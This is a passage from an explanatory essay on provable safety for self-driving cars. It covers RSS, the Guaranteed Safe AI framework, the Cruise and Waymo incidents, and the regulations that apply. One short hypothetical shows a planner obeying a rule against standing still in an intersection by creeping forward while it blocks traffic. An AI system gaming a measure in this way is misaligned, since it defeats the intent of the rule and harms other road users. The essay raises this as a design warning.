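The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich raised a more general problem. A car must recognise when it meets something its designers didn't anticipate, such as a new kind of personal transport. Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee this, and concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". Manheim agreed with the general claim but held that it doesn't affect the narrower aim of building cars that don't cause accidents. Dietterich suggested speaking of "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that is proved if certain assumptions hold, and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce those assumptions.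 Manheim changed the essay's title accordingly.

Another commenter argued that the layer that blocks commands will either restrict the car so much that it drives badly or allow actions that nobody has proved safe. Manheim replied that the problem is hard but solvable, because most RSS rules only limit speed and distance. The guard experiments described earlier partly support both sides, since the guard prevented some collisions but also slowed the car down.

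RSS supports Manheim's narrower claim that engineers can prove something useful about a car without understanding its planner, if they state their assumptions. But the proof covers only what the specification includes, so a car could pass every layer of Manheim's design and still stop across the oncoming lane.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) treats the specification as one of three separate parts of a safety guarantee. The other two are a *world model*, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For self-driving cars, the paper suggests a rulebook whose rules can be temporal-logic formulas, scores or limits on probability. A rule can apply to a whole set of possible behaviours, so it can be used to judge a strategy. In situations the rulebook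 doesn't cover, a backup system would maintain a smaller set of core safety rules. RSS would fit that role well. The paper calls for collective deliberation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

They answer the objection about assumptions by arguing that every approach to safety makes some, and a world model at least makes them explicit. While the car drives, monitors should check whether the assumptions still hold and switch to the backup if they don't. This helps only if the monitors detect the failure, which is the difficulty Dietterich described.

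They also show how a guarantee weakens over time. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, the specification holds with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With ten steps per second and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the guarantee is 99.5 percent for a five-second turn but 94 percent for a minute of driving.

A capable planner can also exploit a badly chosen measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally matches what people want may stop matching it once a system optimises for it. If the rule were "never stand still in an intersection", a planner could obey it by creeping forward at a few centimetres per second while blocking the oncoming lane. The 8-second rule is harder to exploit this way because it depends on where the car's rear bumper is.

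## Incidents on the road and what regulators require

Standing still in a junction can be a mistake, but a rule against it can make a car move when it should stay put. Robotaxis in San Francisco have made both mistakes. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi drove off with an injured pedestrian underneath it, and in 2025, Waymo robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights and held up traffic. Both companies developed their own driving software, so applying RSS and SFF to these incidents is hypothetical, but it can show which decisions a check of the present situation would have changed.

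### The pedestrian in the next lane

On 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crossing on the far side of the intersection. A pedestrian then walked onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic made her stop in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

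The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data, and Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with a California regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged its timelines with those in a report by a law firm that Cruise had hired:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing | 9 km/h |
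| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 22 km/h |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 24 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands 6.5 m ahead of the Cruise car | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering | 31 km/h |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 30 km/h |
| +1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It sets off again to pull over | Up to 12 km/h |
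| +8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 m | 0 |

The car more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

RSS would probably have allowed the acceleration. With the values used earlier, a car at 22 km/h needs about 10 metres to stop in the worst case. The recorded speeds suggest the crossing was still at least 17 metres away when she left the lane.

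The next decision was how to pass a pedestrian who was stuck between two streams of traffic. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way. RSS leaves out the same danger because it checks only pairs of road users that include the car using it.

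Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian entirely if it had commanded the brakes the moment she landed in its lane. It did so about half a second later. The RSS examples also use a half-second response time, so a car that obeyed RSS with that setting could have hit her too.

Exponent's summary adds that the car might have been unable to avoid hitting her even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, since the Nissan struck her 2.1 seconds before she landed. Exponent is more persuasive about human drivers. It estimates that they typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, which would have been too long.

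### Moving off again

The car stopped for a twentieth of a second, then dragged the pedestrian along the road. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was designed to pull over. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error made the software reject that position.

Engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman explains that, despite the name, this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. The car stopped early because the trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, and otherwise it might have gone on for up to 30 metres.

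RSS forbids a stationary car from setting off in a dangerous situation, but the software can apply this rule only if it has everyone's position, and here it had lost track of the pedestrian. A proof that the pull-over would reach its goal wouldn't have helped either, because the goal was wrong.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be under the car. Software could check this rule in an instant if it kept a record of the collision. Cruise chose a similar remedy. It recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software so that they would stay stationary in similar cases (Krisher, 2023).

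Koopman suggests that the original design may have been a response to heavy criticism of earlier robotaxis for getting stranded and blocking traffic. If so, the attempt to fix that bad strategy contributed to another.

### Waiting for permission

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025). The company suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Tow truck operators said they spent hours towing its cars in the meantime.

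Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait five minutes for an answer.

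RSS and SFF would have permitted all of these stops. Asking for help when in doubt is also a sensible strategy for a single car. It failed because many cars did so at once, which no check on one car's surroundings can detect. Stanford CIS also describes how some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

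Waymo promised to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections "more decisively", and to revise its emergency procedures. The information about power cuts could reduce the number of confirmation requests, but people would then have fewer chances to catch the cars' mistakes. Waymo didn't explain in the announcement how it weighed the risks of more requests against those of fewer.

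### A child near a school

The main issue in the Santa Monica collision is the car's approach speed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an empty Waymo car driving at 17 mph (27 km/h) past a queue of vehicles near an elementary school at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old got out of the last vehicle in the queue and ran into the road between that vehicle and a large SUV. The car braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph (40 km/h), but the car had left a 15 mph (24 km/h) zone about 12 metres earlier.

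Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. Using its own model, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

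This comparison concerns the reaction, and a slower approach might have prevented the collision. At constant braking, the distance that takes a car from 17 to 6 mph would bring it to a complete stop from

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}.$$

A car travelling at 15 mph would probably have stopped just short of the child if she had appeared at the same distance. The margin is thin and Waymo's figures are rounded, but the estimate suggests that keeping to the lower limit for a few more metres could have prevented the collision.

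RSS does not clearly settle whether the car's approach was acceptable. Its rule on hidden pedestrians would allow the speed, but the car would not have met Mobileye's conditions for being free of responsibility. NHTSA took up the same issue in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), opening an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time of day, the nearby school and the young pedestrians in the area. NHTSA also noted a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A planner could have used such clues to slow the car before the child was visible.

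### Passing stopped school buses

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin had driven past stopped buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025, and its filing reported no collisions. NHTSA is now examining whether the fix worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for fully installing the new software.

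A car can pass a stopped school bus without breaking either model's collision rules if nobody is in its path. The law forbids passing while the bus's stop arm is out, because children may be about to cross. Like a rule to keep junctions clear, this law concerns only the present, so the car needs only to recognise the bus and obey.

### How much these cases can show

None of these incidents shows how often robotaxis make bad decisions, or whether human drivers make them less often. Waymo's account of the power cut includes the number of dark signals its cars crossed, but not how many cars got stuck or for how long. Journalists and regulators also hear mostly about decisions that went wrong, since nobody files an incident report when a car slows down near a school and meets no one.

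A better decision is also easy to find afterwards. If the Cruise car had braked hard for the pedestrian in the next lane, a driver behind might have hit it. Judging the strategy would require knowing what happens in all similar encounters, including the many in which the pedestrian crosses safely.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Koopman recommends assuming that the reports Cruise commissioned present the company as favourably as possible, and Exponent's report is heavily redacted. The incidents can still establish that certain failures are possible, including some that Cruise's staff had considered far-fetched. The law firm's report quotes staff who called tracking the pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical".

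### The case for a wider definition of safety

Koopman and Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that incidents like these don't fit engineers' definitions of safety. ISO 26262 defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", risk in terms of harm, and harm as physical injury or damage to people. Under these definitions, a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine hasn't necessarily done anything unsafe. Yet San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody has definitively shown that any of them harmed a person, but they took up responders' attention and could have delayed help.

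Koopman and Widen identify four jobs that used to belong to the human driver and that existing definitions largely leave out:

- coping with objects and events that the designers did not foresee
- recognising when conditions exceed what the car can handle, and responding safely
- fitting in with other road users and services, such as fire crews
- obeying legal and ethical limits, even where breaking them might reduce total harm

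They propose treating safety as meeting a set of constraints. One constraint would still be to keep risk low enough, while others could protect particular groups or prohibit certain behaviour. To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose that 100 people die on a city's roads each year, 20 of them pedestrians. Self-driving cars then halve the total to 50, but pedestrian deaths double to 40. A separate limit on pedestrian deaths would rule this out, even though a limit on total deaths would allow it. The quantitative risk norm of Warg and colleagues can include similar limits.

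They also widen the definition of a loss to include "negative societal externalities", such as a blocked street. The definition includes a note that "allocation of blame does not affect whether a loss occurred". So if an oncoming driver failed to brake in the blocked left turn, the crash would count as a loss for the self-driving car's developers to prevent, even though the driver would be at fault under RSS. The traffic jam might also count as a loss.

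The proposal is more convincing about what to count than about how to choose between constraints. Clearing the road quickly and staying put until everyone's position is known are both reasonable requirements, but they conflict in the seconds after a crash. Koopman and Widen also list as a safety problem that robotaxis may draw passengers away from safer public transport, which matters to a city but isn't something a vehicle's planning software can act on. They consider it unreasonable to expect designers to assess every such risk in advance, and they present their definitions as the start of a discussion.

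Their most useful suggestion for driving strategies is to turn effects on other people into rules of behaviour. Their examples include leaving the travel lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software estimates, and avoiding a road where another robotaxi is stuck. The second rule would have been useful during the power cut.

### What current rules ask of driving decisions

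US regulators mostly judge driving decisions after something has gone wrong. Koopman and Widen explain that the federal vehicle standards consist of tests for specific safety features, mainly those of conventional vehicles. Otherwise, NHTSA acts when it finds a defect that poses "an unreasonable risk to safety", usually from a pattern of incidents. NHTSA can use this power to examine driving strategy, as it did when it investigated whether the Santa Monica car was cautious enough, but this doesn't give developers advance guidance on, for example, how slowly to drive past a school.

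ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing has broken. Koopman and Widen quote its aim as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards due to "functional insufficiencies", which can be technical limits or gaps in the specification. The standard also addresses strategy explicitly. *Rationale-aware Autonomous Driving Policy utilizing Safety Force Field implemented on CARLA Simulator* (Suk, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the driving policy as implementing a "vehicle level safety strategy", with developers designing policies that reflect their own strategies. A missing rule about keeping junctions clear could therefore count as a gap in the specification. But the standard keeps the ISO 26262 definition of risk, so it would cover the gap only if people were endangered, not if the only result was a traffic jam.

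Suk and colleagues suggest that RSS or SFF could help manufacturers justify their cars' decisions under this standard, because both give a mathematical reason for each intervention. But such a reason isn't enough. In their simulations of traffic without aggressive drivers, a car using an RSS implementation went 25 percent longer without an accident than the simulator's built-in driver, but reached only a third as many destinations.

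IEEE 2846, also from 2022, covers the kind of assumptions that RSS uses as inputs. It specifies which assumptions about other road users a safety model must consider in common situations, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but doesn't set their numerical values. The standard makes the assumptions behind a vehicle's reaction explicit. A planner can use the same assumptions, but the standard doesn't require it to choose one course of action over another.

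United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, forbids the system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". "Foreseeable" could extend to decisions made well before the danger, though the rule still concerns only collisions. The UN forum for vehicle rules has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. How far this regulation covers driving strategy depends on what the manufacturer's argument addresses and what the authorities insist it address.

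Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to setting a standard for driving strategies. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That phrase covers choices made before any danger arises, since careful drivers slow down near a school at drop-off time and think about where they will end up before they turn. But it is too vague for software to check, and the government must fill in the detail in its statement. In 2025 the government announced that the full scheme would take effect in the second half of 2027.

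The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic infractions, so more precise rules apply. Drivers in Britain may not enter a yellow box at a junction if stationary vehicles will force them to stop inside it. A self-driving car that often got stuck in these boxes could fail the requirement without ever being in a collision.
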